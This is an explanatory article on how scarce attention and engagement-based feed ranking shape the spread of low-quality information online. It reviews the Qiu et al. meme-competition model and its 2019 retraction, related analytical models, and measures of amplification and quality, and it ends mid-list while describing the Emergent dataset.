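# How limited attention and platform ranking affect the spread of low-quality information

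## Attention, ranking and the meaning of "low quality"

A feed is the list of posts that a social media platform such as Facebook or X shows a user. People post far more than anyone can read, so each user sees only a small fraction of all posts. On the large platforms, software largely selects which ones. Some posts are false, misleading or simply poor. Researchers in computer science and the social sciences have studied when limited attention and automatic ranking let such posts spread as far as good ones, or farther. Their findings conflict, partly because they measure quality differently and compare feeds with different alternatives.

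### Scarce attention

In a 1971 essay quoted at length in the Conversable Economist blog post *Economics of Information Overload* (2015), the economist Herbert Simon argued that information uses up the attention of whoever receives it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Most of the cost of information therefore falls on the reader, and Simon urged friends to include their reading time when working out what the *New York Times* cost them. Online, one person can post a hundred worthless items in an afternoon and leave thousands of readers to sort through them. Simon also held that an information system reduces the demands on its users' attention only if it takes in more information than it puts out. A ranked feed is meant to filter information in this way.

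Hodas and Lerman (2012), in *How Visibility and Divided Attention Constrain Social Contagion*, measured the effect of limited attention on Twitter. They collected three weeks of tweets containing web links in the autumn of 2010, when Twitter listed posts newest first. After filtering out links whose sharing pattern suggested spam or an organised campaign, they had 2,072 links and about 487,000 users. To remove the effect of repetition, they looked at users whom a link had reached exactly once. A user's chance of passing the link on was roughly inversely proportional to the number of accounts they followed. The fitted curve gives a chance of about 3.4% for someone following 10 accounts and about 0.6% for someone following 100.

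Timing mattered as much. Retweets peaked about two minutes after a link arrived, then fell steeply as newer posts pushed it down the screen. The drop came from lost visibility, since Hodas and Lerman found that a link's age made almost no difference for at least ten days. When a week-old link reached a new user, it did about as well as a fresh one. They cite a 2008 case in which Google News mistakenly featured a six-year-old story about United Airlines filing for bankruptcy protection, and the airline's share price plummeted.

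Hodas and Lerman then estimated how "interesting" each link was, meaning how likely a random user was to retweet it after one exposure. Links of similar interest differed in reach by up to five orders of magnitude. However, they inferred each post's position from timing without observing users' screens, and an interesting link need not be accurate. Scarce attention weakens the relationship between a post's quality and its reach, which can help a poor post or bury it, so it does not by itself favour bad content. Modellers often represent limited attention with a single number, the attention depth α, which is how many recent posts a user considers before acting.

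### How a platform assembles a feed

In a chronological feed, a user sees posts from the accounts they follow, newest first. These usually include reshared posts, so an item can still go viral without ranking. Twitter's feed was almost purely chronological until 2016, according to Arvind Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). Keeping up with a chronological feed gets harder as people follow more accounts. Instagram reported that by 2016, before it introduced ranking, its users were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds.

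A ranked feed starts from a pool of candidate posts. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) describes the 2023 version of X's system, which gathered roughly 1,500 posts per request, about half from accounts the user followed and the rest from elsewhere on the platform. Filters then discard some candidates. The description X published with its newer code (X, 2026) lists duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from blocked or muted accounts. For each remaining post, a machine-learning model estimates how likely the user is to like, reply to, repost, or report it. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds the results into one score, lowers the scores of additional posts by the same author, and sorts the posts by score.

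Engagement ranking orders posts by how likely the user is to react to them. Facebook, YouTube and TikTok count different reactions (YouTube's system mainly predicts watch time), but Narayanan considers the similarities between platforms far larger than the differences. The predictions are based mostly on how people with similar past behaviour reacted to similar posts. They are good at finding what will be popular across millions of people, but poor for any one person. Users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them on most platforms, and a little over 5% on TikTok.

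Engagement also feeds back into the ranking. If a user reacts to the first, third and sixth of ten posts, those reactions partly reflect the user's preferences and partly the greater attention people give to posts near the top. A platform that fails to separate the two will misread the effects of its own past ranking as the user's preferences. The basic calculation does not include accuracy, although platforms do remove some posts and demote others that their classifiers label harmful.

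### Amplification and its baseline

Amplification is how much more exposure a kind of content gets under one ranking than under a stated baseline. Choosing that baseline is difficult, and Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022), in *What Will “Amplification” Mean in Court?*, find none that suits every platform.

Studies of ranking usually use the chronological feed as the baseline. When Twitter introduced ranking, it kept 1% of users on the old feed, which later gave researchers a control group. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) compares the reach of a set of tweets among users with the ranked feed to its reach in this control group. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), Morosini, Cen and colleagues instead had the same test accounts browse both of X's feeds. They divide a content type's share of the ranked feed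 by its share of the chronological feed, subtract 1 and express the result as a percentage, so 0% means equal shares.

If 6 in every 100 posts in a ranked feed link to unreliable websites, compared with 4 in 100 in the chronological feed, the ratio is 6/4 = 1.5, and the ranking amplifies such posts by 50%. If last year's version of the ranking showed 8 in 100, the ratio relative to that version is 6/8 = 0.75, and amplification is minus 25%. A critic could therefore report that the platform boosts unreliable sites while the platform reports that it has cut them back, and both calculations would be correct.

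Ratios can also mislead about scale. A rise from 1 post in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 is an amplification of 100%, but it adds only one post per thousand. For part of their analysis, Morosini and colleagues use the difference between the two shares because it reflects how much extra content reaches the user. They also warn that X's ranked feed includes posts from accounts the user does not follow, while its chronological feed does not. Comparing the two therefore measures the effect of everything that changes when a user switches feeds, not only the order of the posts.

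A chronological baseline isn't neutral either. It rewards accounts that post often and has no defence against spam, as Stray and colleagues point out, and on YouTube or Spotify a list of every new item would be useless. Researchers have therefore tried other comparisons:

- *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) compares what left-leaning and right-leaning test accounts saw on X with what politically balanced accounts saw. This can reveal that the platform treats partisans differently, but it cannot show what anyone would have seen without ranking.
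- *Evaluating Twitter's Algorithmic Amplification of Low-Credibility Content* (2023) compares tweets of low and high credibility that had similar engagement and came from accounts with similar followings. Since ranking responds to engagement, holding engagement equal leaves out any advantage that unreliable posts gain by provoking more of it.

The most extreme baseline for measuring amplification is no platform at all. *Lecture II* (2024) gives the example of a noticeboard outside a village shop, which amplifies every notice pinned to it compared with a village that has no board. On that baseline all posts are amplified, so the term no longer distinguishes good posts from bad ones.

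### Four measures of quality

In a simulation, the modeller can give each item a number for its quality and then check whether the best items spread most widely. *Limited individual attention and online virality of low-quality information* (Qiu, Oliveira and colleagues, 2017), which its authors retracted in 2019, does this for memes, meaning any items that people can copy to one another, such as links, images or claims. The number might stand for the originality of an idea, the beauty of a picture or the truth of a statement. But in the model a higher number also makes users more likely to share the item, so a false rumour that people love to repeat would count as high quality. The simulation therefore assumes that users have some good judgement and tests whether the network preserves it. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that in real data one can rarely measure quality, or even define it in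 advance.

A fact-checker's verdict comes closest to what most people mean by misinformation, because somebody has examined the claim, but fact-checking is slow and expensive. *SciLander* (2022), a study of science news, notes that judging claims or articles one by one requires a very large number of labels, and that one article may contain several claims of which only some are wrong. Li and Gao observe that when a platform first ranks a new post, no one has yet ruled on whether it is true. Fact-checkers also choose what to check, so the stories with verdicts are not a random sample of those in circulation.

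Many studies therefore judge a post by the publisher it links to. They define a low-credibility source as a website that outside assessors have rated as often publishing false or misleading material, and they apply the label to any post that links to it. This method assumes that most of what such a site publishes is misinformation. For *Anatomy of an online misinformation network* (2018), reviewers tested the assumption by reading a random sample of 50 articles from listed sites. They excluded six that made no factual claim. They also counted unverified articles as misinformation, which biases the test somewhat in the method's favour.

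Source ratings misjudge some stories from both reliable and unreliable outlets. *Different Spirals of Sameness* (2019) recounts how *The Guardian* reported meetings between Paul Manafort, Donald Trump's former campaign chairman, and Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks. Other well-regarded outlets criticised the story for relying on anonymous sources and giving no verifiable details. Conspiracy sites such as Natural News also attacked it, in this case with some justification. A measure based on sources would classify the disputed report as reliable news and the attacks on it as misinformation. It would also miss any falsehood posted without a link.

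The remaining measure is whether users, when shown a post again or asked about it directly, say they wanted to see it. Their answers can differ sharply from what they clicked on. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports that Twitter users did not prefer the political tweets that the platform's ranking picked for them. But satisfaction with a post does not show that it is true. Narayanan remarks that people who consume election misinformation may love it, and the Twitter study found that ranking by stated preference might reinforce echo chambers, in which users mostly see views they already hold.

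Platform audits often measure things other than accuracy, such as insults or partisan hostility. An insulting post may be accurate, so evidence that a feed amplifies toxicity does not show that it amplifies falsehood.

### Comparing quality with popularity

Qiu and colleagues measure how closely items' popularity follows their quality scores using Kendall's τ (tau), a standard measure of agreement between two rankings. They call the result the discriminative power of the network. The calculation checks, for every pair of items, whether the better one is also more popular.

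Suppose four posts rank A, B, C, D by quality and A, C, B, D by popularity. Four items make six pairs. In five of them (A and B, A and C, A and D, B and D, C and D) the two rankings agree. They disagree only about B and C. With no ties, τ is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the total:

τ = (5 − 1) / 6 = 4/6 ≈ 0.67

A τ of 1 means that the two orders match completely, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other. If τ is 0.1, the better of two randomly chosen items is the more popular 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Because τ uses only the order, a poor post that beats a good one counts as one disagreeing pair whether it reaches one more person or a million more.

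### Attention, ranking, manipulation and taste

When a false story reaches more people than a true one, the result may be due to scarce attention or to the ranking rule. With scarce attention, the false story could have spread further by luck, because it happened to be near the top when more people looked. If so, false stories should also sometimes outperform true ones in chronological feeds among honest users, and more often as people post more. If the ranking rule is responsible, the result should change when the same users receive the same posts in a different order.

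The false story's lead may also come from deliberate manipulation. An inauthentic account, run by software or a person, poses as an ordinary user to push content, and an operator with enough of these accounts can fill many feeds at once. Hodas and Lerman faced this problem as early as 2010, when their raw data mixed ordinary sharing with advertising and spam campaigns by people and bots. If manipulation is the cause, removing the inauthentic accounts should remove most of the false story's lead.

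Another explanation, which competes with all of these, is that people may prefer the false story to the true one. Li and Gao summarise earlier research that attributes the spread of misinformation to its novelty, the emotion it arouses and differences in how easily people are deceived. On this explanation, the false story would spread further even if everyone saw both stories equally often, and changing the feed would do little to prevent that.

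Users' tastes are hard to separate from the effects of ranking, because engagement ranking learns from what people have already chosen and then determines what they can choose next. Narayanan attributes many familiar complaints about social media to the two together, and thinks researchers are not close to separating them. Morosini and colleagues partly avoided this problem by running accounts whose every like and follow came from a language model working from a fixed written persona, so that the user's character could not change in response to the feed. This isolates how a platform responds to a given taste, but the taste is a language model's simulation of a voter's and may differ from a real voter's.

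## The 2017 model of memes competing for attention

Qiu and colleagues retracted their 2017 paper in January 2019 because of a software bug and a discrepancy in their modelling, according to an editor's note on Akpan's *Study retracted* (2017). The rules and results below come from their corrected version. Their model tests whether a network preserves its users' preference for good posts. It was developed from simpler models in which all posts have the same quality.

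### Viral memes without differences in quality

A few hashtags spread across much of Twitter, while most disappear almost at once. Lilian Weng and colleagues at Indiana University found that a model can reproduce this pattern without assuming that the successful hashtags were more interesting or that influential people backed them. According to the university's announcement, *Whether tweets live or die depends more on network, competition for attention* (2012), they analysed 120 million retweets involving 12.5 million users and 1.3 million hashtags, then built a simulation. Each simulated user kept a time-ordered list of posts, passed some on to neighbours and forgot the rest after a while. No meme was inherently more attractive than any other, yet most disappeared quickly and a few went viral, much as in the Twitter data. When the researchers removed either the network or the limit on attention,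 the results no longer matched the data. Weng and colleagues accepted that content may affect a post's success, but their result means that very unequal popularity is not in itself evidence of unequal quality.

Gleeson, Ward and colleagues (2013), in *Competition-induced criticality in a model of meme popularity*, simplified this model enough to solve it mathematically. Each user's screen holds one meme. At every step, one random user either posts a new meme, with probability μ, or sends out the meme already on their screen. That meme then replaces the one on each follower's screen.

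Suppose that every user follows ten accounts and has ten followers, and that nobody posts anything new. When a user holding a meme takes a turn, the meme can gain ten screens. But each of the ten accounts the user follows is just as likely to take a turn, and any of them can overwrite the meme. The meme therefore has ten chances of losing one screen for every chance of gaining ten. On average it neither grows nor shrinks, so how far it spreads depends on luck. Most memes soon lose all their screens, while a few have a long run of gains.

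Mathematicians call this a critical branching process, because it sits exactly on the border between dying out and growing without limit. The probability that a meme receives n shares is then roughly proportional to 1/n^1.5, where 1.5 is called the popularity exponent. For each tenfold increase in popularity, the fraction of memes that reach it falls only about threefold, so enormous successes are rare but to be expected. New memes tip the balance slightly towards dying out, which caps popularity at a level proportional to 1/μ², so halving μ raises the cap fourfold.

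Gleeson, Ward and colleagues point out that the popularity distributions of baby names, YouTube views, Facebook apps and Twitter hashtags all have exponents below 2, typically close to 1.5. Older models, in which items attract followers in proportion to their popularity, give exponents of 2 or more. In Gleeson, Ward and colleagues' own model, the exponent changes if a few accounts have enormous followings. Kim, Park and Yook (2016) dispute this in *The origin of the criticality in meme popularity distribution on complex networks*. In their simulations, the exponent stayed near 1.5 on every type of network, as long as μ was above zero and below about 0.1.

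A more realistic version of the model allows users to look back at older posts. In *The effects of network structure, competition and memory time on social spreading* (2015), Gleeson, O'Sullivan and colleagues fitted this version to a year of hashtags from Spain's 15M protest movement, which began in 2011. In their simulations, between 37% and 50% of memes were never retweeted, depending on the network, even though all memes were equally attractive. A meme's expected popularity increased linearly with the number of followers of the person who first posted it.

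Plata, Pigani and colleagues (2020), in *Neutral Theory for competing attention in social networks*, used the mathematics that ecologists apply to competing species when none has an advantage. They found that a meme holds users' attention for less time when users post more new memes, have more followers on average, or differ more in how many followers they have.

Real users presumably have preferences, which all these models leave out. The models can explain why popularity is unequal, but not how much users' good judgement still affects what spreads when many memes compete for attention.

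### The rules of the model

Qiu and colleagues simulate 1,000 users with an average of 20 connections each. The connections run both ways, and a few users have far more of them than the rest, as on real platforms. Each user has a feed containing the α most recent messages from their connections. At every step:

1. The simulation picks one user at random.
2. With probability μ, the user posts a new meme. Its quality f is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.
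3. Otherwise, with probability 1 − μ, the user reshares one of the α messages in the feed. The probability of choosing message m is its quality divided by the total quality of everything in the feed:

   P(m) = f(m) / Σf

4. The message goes to the top of the feeds of all the user's connections. Any feed that now has more than α messages loses its oldest one.

The researchers let the simulation run until the number of different memes in circulation stabilized. They then followed 100,000 new memes from first post to disappearance, counting how often users shared each one. They repeated this 20 times, tracking two million memes in total for each setting.

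Raising the information load, μ, increases the fraction of messages that carry a new meme. It does not change the number of messages or the length of anyone's feed, since one user sends one message at every step. Users in a high-load network mostly see memes that nobody has yet chosen to pass on, whereas most memes seen in a low-load network are ones that other users have already chosen to share.

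### Choosing from a short feed

Suppose a feed contains four posts with qualities 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. The qualities add up to 1.6, so the user reshares the best post with probability 0.9/1.6, or about 56%, and the weakest with probability of about 6%. Although the user prefers quality, 44% of the time they reshare something other than the best post.

Multiple copies of a low-quality meme can cancel a better meme's advantage. If the feed instead holds the 0.9 post and three copies of the same 0.3 post, the total is 1.8 and the copies account for half of it, so the two memes are equally likely to spread. A meme of quality 0.1 would need nine copies to match the 0.9 post. Since an item that has already spread is likely to appear in a feed more than once, a mediocre meme that spreads early by chance can keep spreading.

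Now suppose the original four posts arrive in random order and the user sees only the newest ones. With α = 2, the best post is missing from view half the time, and the user cannot choose it then. When it is in view, the user picks it 75% or 90% of the time, depending on which post accompanies it. Averaging over all six possible pairs gives 40%. The same calculation for other depths gives these probabilities:

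| Posts the user sees (α) | Chance of resharing the best post | Chance of resharing the weakest post |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 40% | 10% |
| 3 | 50% | 7% |
| 4 | 56% | 6% |

At α = 1 the user sees only one post, so quality has no effect. Each extra post the user sees raises the best post's chance of being picked, first by 15 percentage points, then by about 10, then by 7. The choice rule still limits how discerning users can be, and even someone who sees the whole feed is only nine times as likely to pick the 0.9 post as the 0.1 post.

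### The effects of load and attention

In the full simulation, better memes are more popular on average, but their advantage shrinks as μ rises. When μ is very low, a meme of very high quality has a disproportionate chance of success. If nobody posts anything new, one meme eventually takes over every feed, and Qiu and colleagues note that it is usually a good one but need not be. At μ = 1, everyone posts new memes and nobody reshares, so no meme can spread.

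At μ = 0.75, users post three new memes for every one they reshare. Even if each reshare went to a different meme, two-thirds of memes would never be reshared. Heavy load therefore weakens the link between quality and popularity largely because most memes, good or bad, never reach anyone beyond their first audience.

The discriminative power τ, which measures how closely the memes' ranking by popularity matches their ranking by quality, falls as μ rises or α shrinks. Qiu and colleagues found similar results when they used mutual information instead of τ, and when they varied the size and density of the network.

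A network with a high τ may still be a poor place for ideas if a handful of memes crowd out everything else. The researchers therefore also measured diversity, using entropy:

H = −Σ P(m) log P(m)

Here P(m) is the fraction of all feed slots that meme m occupies. If one meme fills every slot, H is 0. If four memes each fill a quarter of the slots, H is about 1.39 (using natural logarithms). If one of the four fills 97% and the others 1% each, H drops to about 0.17. Because longer feeds can hold more memes, the researchers divide H by its value at μ = 1, where it reaches its maximum.

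As μ rises, diversity increases but discriminative power falls. When there are few new posts, high-quality memes dominate and little else survives, while many new posts allow a great variety of memes to circulate but make quality matter less. Greater attention (α) reduces this trade-off. After correction for feed length, α has almost no effect on diversity, but a larger α gives a higher τ at the same level of diversity. When α is large enough, the model network can keep a very wide range of memes in circulation with only a small loss of τ.

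### Estimates from Twitter and Tumblr

Qiu and colleagues had no measure of the quality of real posts, apart from a comparison of true and false stories shared on Facebook, but they could estimate the two parameters. For μ, they took a million Twitter users and divided each user's number of original tweets by the total of original tweets and retweets. Values ranged from 0 to 1, with a mean of about 0.75. The most common value was 1, for users who posted but never retweeted.

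They estimated α from about ten million scrolling sessions in the mobile app of the blogging platform Tumblr, recorded over two weeks in 2016. A session ended after half an hour without activity. They counted how often a user scrolled at least 500 pixels and then stopped for at least a second, which happened about 14 times per session on average. A one-second stop is a generous definition of attention, since it includes posts the user barely read.

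When the researchers gave every simulated user the average μ and α, τ was roughly 70% of the maximum, which the model reaches with light load (μ at 0.5 or below) and deep attention (α at 50 or above). When they instead drew each user's μ and α from the distributions in the data, τ was only about 0.17. Ignoring ties, this means the better of two randomly chosen memes would be the more popular one about 58% of the time.

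The estimate of μ depends heavily on what counts as a new meme. Qiu and colleagues treat every tweet that is not a retweet as new, so a rumour that a thousand people each describe in their own words counts as a thousand new memes. In the Spanish protest data, Gleeson, O'Sullivan and colleagues counted a hashtag as new only on its first appearance, and any later use as copying. They found 322,799 different hashtags among about 5.9 million uses, which puts μ at no more than 0.055. That figure comes from a single protest movement, whose supporters had good reason to repeat one another's hashtags, but that alone can't explain the gap between 0.055 and 0.75.

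The model's results are also evidence against the higher figure. Qiu and colleagues compared the popularity of simulated memes with that of real hashtags and found a similar pattern, with a few huge successes, only when μ was below 0.2. At high μ, no simulated meme went viral. They measured popularity by hashtag but load by individual tweet. If hashtags are the right unit for both, the real load is much lower than 0.75 and the model predicts a higher τ. The value of 0.17 is best read as the model's result under one definition of a new post.

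### Why differences between users lower τ

Average attention was about the same in both calibrations, but the one with varied users gave a much lower τ. This is because each additional post a user sees raises the best post's chance of being reshared by less than the one before, as the table above shows. Suppose half of all users see one post and the other half see three. The average is two, but the best post's chance of being reshared is about 37%, the midpoint of 25% and 50%, instead of the 40% it has when everyone sees two. The loss in a single choice is small, but a meme has to get through many such choices to spread.

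Qiu and colleagues tested this with a second version of the model, in which users scroll. In each session a user either posts something new and leaves, or scrolls down the feed, resharing along the way. After each post the user stops with probability q. If q is 0.1 for everybody, the average session covers ten posts. To match the Tumblr data, the researchers let q vary from session to session over a wide range around 0.1. For Twitter they used a range from 0.01, where sessions average about 100 posts, to 0.19, where they average about five.

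Increasing this variation raises the average number of posts seen, because the longest sessions become extremely long, but τ still fell. The very long sessions added little to the network's ability to distinguish good posts from bad ones, while the very short sessions seriously reduced it. In this model, then, average attention is a poor guide to how well a network selects for quality. A platform's users could scroll further on average even as a growing share of its reshares came from people who had looked at only one or two posts.

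This test varied only attention, whereas the drop to 0.17 also reflects differences in μ. The researchers do not give separate figures for the effects of attention and μ.

### The model as a random walk

*Analytical study of quality-biased competition dynamics for memes in social media* (Notarmuzi and Castellano, 2018) derives formulas for a simplified version of the model, whereas simulations show what happens at particular settings. It follows one meme and uses a single number to measure how widely and how prominently that meme appears across all feeds. The meme scores α points for each feed where it is at the top, α − 1 where it is second, and so on down to 1 where the next message will push it out, and 0 where it is absent. The number is the total of these scores.

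This total follows a random walk, meaning that it moves up and down at random. When a user reshares the meme into a feed that lacks it, the total rises by α. When another message enters a feed that contains the meme, the meme moves down one place and the total falls by 1. If the total reaches zero, the meme is extinct and cannot return.

To work out the probabilities, Notarmuzi and Castellano assume that each message goes to just one other random user. Let c be the fraction of users whose feeds contain the meme, and suppose that c is small. At each step:

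- The total falls by 1 with probability c.
- The total rises by α with probability c × (1 − μ) × f/α. The user must hold the meme, must be resharing instead of posting, and must choose this meme from the α on offer.

Multiplying each change by its probability gives the average movement per step:

c × [(1 − μ)f − 1]

The bracketed term is negative unless μ = 0 and f = 1, so almost every meme drifts towards extinction. The drift is slower the closer (1 − μ)f is to 1.

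Quality and load affect the result only through this product. A meme of quality 0.9 in a busy network (μ = 0.5) has the same prospects as a meme of quality 0.5 in a quiet one (μ = 0.1), because the product is 0.45 in both cases.

Under the same probabilities, a meme receives an average of (1 − μ)f / [1 − (1 − μ)f] reshares. At μ = 0.1, the average is about 4.3 for a meme of quality 0.9 and 0.4 for one of quality 0.3, a ratio of more than eleven to one. At μ = 0.5, the heavier load reduces these averages to about 0.8 and 0.2, a ratio of less than five to one, so the drop is much larger for the higher-quality meme.

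These numbers illustrate the direction of the effect and are not predictions. Notarmuzi and Castellano write the chance of selection as f/α, which treats every competing post as having the maximum quality of 1. Competing posts in the model have lower quality, so memes do better than the formula suggests. Their closest check of the random walk against the full model used memes that all had quality 1, where this approximation introduces no error.

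The formulas give a popularity exponent of 1.5 if all memes have quality 1 and new ones are very rare, as in the earlier equal-quality model of Gleeson, Ward and colleagues. If quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the exponent rises to 2. Large successes become rarer because low-quality memes die out before they can become popular by chance. Qiu and colleagues measured an exponent of 1.94 for Twitter hashtags, close to this prediction. *Diffusion approximation of a network model of meme popularity* (2022) uses related methods to follow the rise and fall of individual memes in the equal-quality model.

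However, a matching exponent is weak evidence that the model is right. Notarmuzi and Castellano list other measurements that don't fit it. Retweet cascades have an exponent of about 2.3, reply trees have one of about 4, and the popularity of web links on Twitter follows a different type of curve. The model also predicts a close relationship between how long a meme lasts and how popular it becomes, which researchers have not found on Twitter. And its results barely change with the shape of the network, although real users in certain positions have a disproportionate effect on what spreads.

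### Disagreement over attention

Qiu and colleagues attribute low discriminative power to both information load and limited attention. The random-walk analysis supports load as a cause much better than it supports limited attention. Notarmuzi and Castellano found that the distribution of popularity has "practically no dependence" on α, the length of the feed. A longer feed only makes memes last longer.

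This may be because α cancels out in the formula for the average movement per step. Doubling the length of the feed keeps a post on view twice as long, but it also doubles the number of posts competing with it each time the user makes a choice, so the expected number of reshares stays the same.

Part of the apparent conflict comes from measuring different things. A popularity distribution shows how many memes were shared once, ten times or a thousand times, but not which ones. If the best and worst memes swapped places, the distribution would stay the same but τ would change sign. Notarmuzi and Castellano do not calculate τ, so their result about the distribution cannot contradict the claim that τ rises with α.

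Notarmuzi and Castellano also plotted average popularity against quality for several values of α, with μ at 0.1, and again describe the effect as very weak. This is harder to reconcile with the results of Qiu and colleagues, who made the same kind of plot at the same μ and reported that greater attention favoured the best memes more strongly. The networks may account for some of the difference. Notarmuzi and Castellano varied α in a network where each message reached one random user, while Qiu and colleagues used one with 20 connections per user. With more connections, several copies of a popular meme are more likely to arrive in the same feed, and copies can dominate a short feed more easily. The random-walk calculation leaves out these duplicates.

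The averages may also hide a lot of random variation in popularity. If a larger α made each meme's popularity more predictable without changing its expected value, τ would rise but the plotted averages would not change. Neither paper tests this. Both analyses find that a larger share of new posts weakens selection for quality. The claim about attention is best supported for very small α, where users have almost nothing to choose from.

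A small change to the rules has a larger effect than any plausible change in α. Notarmuzi and Castellano also tested a version in which users reject any meme they have already seen. Quality and popularity became strongly correlated at μ = 0.01, because a lucky meme could no longer keep circulating among the same people and its spread depended on new people sharing it. The change also eliminated the few extremely popular memes that appear in both the original model and Twitter data. Real platforms fall somewhere between the two versions. X, for example, filters out posts that a user has already seen, but the same claim can return in another person's words.

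### Assumptions about quality, users and feeds

The model gives each meme a single quality score that all users agree on, so it doesn't represent partisans who would rate the same article very differently. It also leaves out segregated communities, which Qiu and colleagues suggest adding in later work. On a divided platform, selection could look poor even if each group successfully promotes the posts it considers best.

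Users can also judge quality instantly and without effort, and they always lean towards better memes. This makes the simulation a favourable test of the idea that good content wins in an open contest. If selection works badly even here, it will probably work worse where people are easily fooled. Under the same assumption, a low-quality meme can beat a better one by luck, but on average the better one has at least as good a chance of spreading, so the model cannot explain falsehoods that consistently outperform the truth.

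Later models built on the same rules relax this assumption. In *Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media* (2023), each post has one score for quality and another for how engaging it is, and users at first respond only to the second score. *Quantifying the Vulnerabilities of the Online Public Square to Adversarial Manipulation Tactics* (2019) also separates quality from appeal for posts by inauthentic accounts. Good posts are also rarer in both models than in the 2017 model. One new meme in ten has a quality above 0.9 in the 2017 model, compared with one in a hundred in *Friction Interventions*.

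Finally, the simulated feed is purely chronological. Qiu and colleagues consider this a realistic simplification because all platforms strongly prioritize recent posts, but they acknowledge that Facebook, for example, also considers popularity and engagement. In their model, a good post disappears from view only because newer ones arrive. Ranking by engagement could keep it in view longer, along with bad posts that provoke many replies.

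The researchers suggest that platforms could raise discriminative power by limiting the number of posts, especially by acting against automated accounts that flood the network with low-quality material. The basic model supports this proposal only indirectly, because it varies the proportion of new memes while keeping the total number of messages fixed, and it assumes that all users are honest people with the same preference for quality.

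## The retraction, and what sharing data show about true and false stories

In June 2017, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that, at realistic levels of load and attention, low-quality memes were "just as likely to go viral" as high-quality ones. They offered this as an explanation for the amount of misinformation online. They retracted the paper after finding that the model, run correctly, gives high-quality memes a large advantage. The corrected result did not match real sharing data, in which false stories seemed to spread at least as well as true ones.

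### The two errors

Filippo Menczer, the Indiana University professor who led the project, explained the original claim to BuzzFeed News with the example of a user who sees only five posts and shares one because it is interesting. If the user had looked at 20 posts, they might have found something more trustworthy, or a post exposing the first one as fake. Dozens of news outlets covered the study, according to *A Viral Study About Fake News Was Just Retracted* (Lee, 2019).

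The researchers found the mistakes themselves in the spring of 2018, while trying to reproduce their results. They alerted the journal at once, according to a Rolling Stone report quoted in the blog post *Widely cited study of fake news retracted by researchers* (2019), and the journal then took almost a year to choose between a correction and a retraction. It retracted the paper on 7 January 2019. Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of the watchdog Retraction Watch, told Vice that retractions take three years on average. A retraction does not imply misconduct. Under Committee on Publication Ethics guidelines quoted in the blog post, an honest error justifies a retraction if it makes the findings unreliable.

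One error was a software bug, which gave a discriminative power τ of 0.15 instead of 0.17 for the simulation in which users differed in load and attention as they do on real platforms. The more serious error was that Qiu and colleagues had used the wrong data for a chart comparing the popularity of high-quality memes, defined as the best two-thirds, with that of the remaining third. In the published chart, the two groups did about equally well. With the right data, the popularity of high-quality memes was "substantially broader", meaning that it extended to much larger successes, while low-quality memes "do not become popular", according to the retraction notice quoted in IFLScience's *There's something wrong with that viral study about fake news*.

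The Cosmos article *Fake news journal paper revealed as fake news* calls the new result the exact opposite of the published one. That overstates the change, since the original paper had reported no difference between the groups, rather than an advantage for low-quality information.

### A low τ with a large advantage for quality

The correction to τ makes little difference. If ties are ignored, the chance that the better of two random memes is also the more popular rises from 57.5% to 58.5%. But the corrected chart seems to conflict with both figures. A τ of 0.17 suggests that quality has little effect on popularity, yet low-quality memes never succeed in the chart.

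This is probably because τ weights every pair of memes equally, and most memes barely spread. The order of those memes is largely luck, and pairs of them far outnumber the pairs that include a very popular meme. The invented figures below show the effect for nine memes, listed from best to worst. The two columns differ only in the popularity of meme A.

| Meme | Shares if A goes viral | Shares if A does not |
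|---|---|---|
| A (best) | 900 | 9 |
| B | 3 | 3 |
| C | 7 | 7 |
| D | 1 | 1 |
| E | 8 | 8 |
| F | 4 | 4 |
| G | 6 | 6 |
| H | 2 | 2 |
| I (worst) | 5 | 5 |

Nine memes make 36 pairs. Meme A is both better and more popular than each of the other eight, which gives eight agreeing pairs. Among the other eight memes, quality and popularity are unrelated, with 14 pairs agreeing and 14 disagreeing. The result is the same in both columns:

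τ = (22 − 14) / 36 ≈ 0.22

Splitting the memes as Qiu and colleagues did puts the best two-thirds (A to F) in one group and the worst third (G to I) in the other. If A goes viral, the better group averages about 154 shares and the worse group about 4. If A does not, the averages are about 5 and 4. The same low τ is therefore compatible with charts like the corrected one, where all the big successes are of high quality, and charts like the withdrawn one.

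The real simulation tracked two million memes, many of them tied, so the example shows only that the two results can coexist. τ alone is also a poor measure of what users see. If A goes viral in the example, it accounts for 900 of the 936 shares, so someone scrolling through this network would mostly see the best meme.

### What the authors withdrew and what stands

The authors stated in the notice that all the other results remained valid, including the fall in τ as load rises or attention shrinks, and the weak overall correlation between quality and popularity in the calibrated model. But they withdrew the conclusion that had attracted most of the press coverage, which was that overload and limited attention are enough to make bad content as successful as good content.

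Menczer told Rolling Stone that limited attention still plays a role in spreading low-quality information, but that playing a role is different from fully explaining the spread. He told Lee that attention was "an important ingredient" but did not seem sufficient by itself, at least in this model.

Some summaries still overstate the results that survived the retraction. The editor's note on Akpan's article says that the more overwhelmed readers are, the more likely they are to share low-quality information. Qiu and colleagues' surviving results concern simulated users whose preference for quality the researchers had fixed in advance. The researchers did not observe any overwhelmed people.

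Menczer also maintained that data from real platforms still showed false news spreading well, but reporters gave different accounts of his claim. Rolling Stone wrote that he said false news is just as likely to be shared as real news, while Lee wrote that he said it is more likely to go viral. A collection of articles shared on Facebook supports the first version, and a much larger collection of rumours on Twitter supports the second.

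### The Emergent articles on Facebook

The original paper compared its simulation with data from Emergent, a rumour-tracking project that has since closed. Between September 2014 and March 2015, Emergent's reporters picked out claims from articles that people were sharing on social media, and judged whether each claim was true. Qiu and colleagues sorted the articles into two groups:

- **High quality (742 articles):** 464 supported 56 true claims, and 278 debunked 72 false ones.
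- **Low quality (383 articles):** 373 spread 90 false claims, and 10 cast doubt on 3 true ones.

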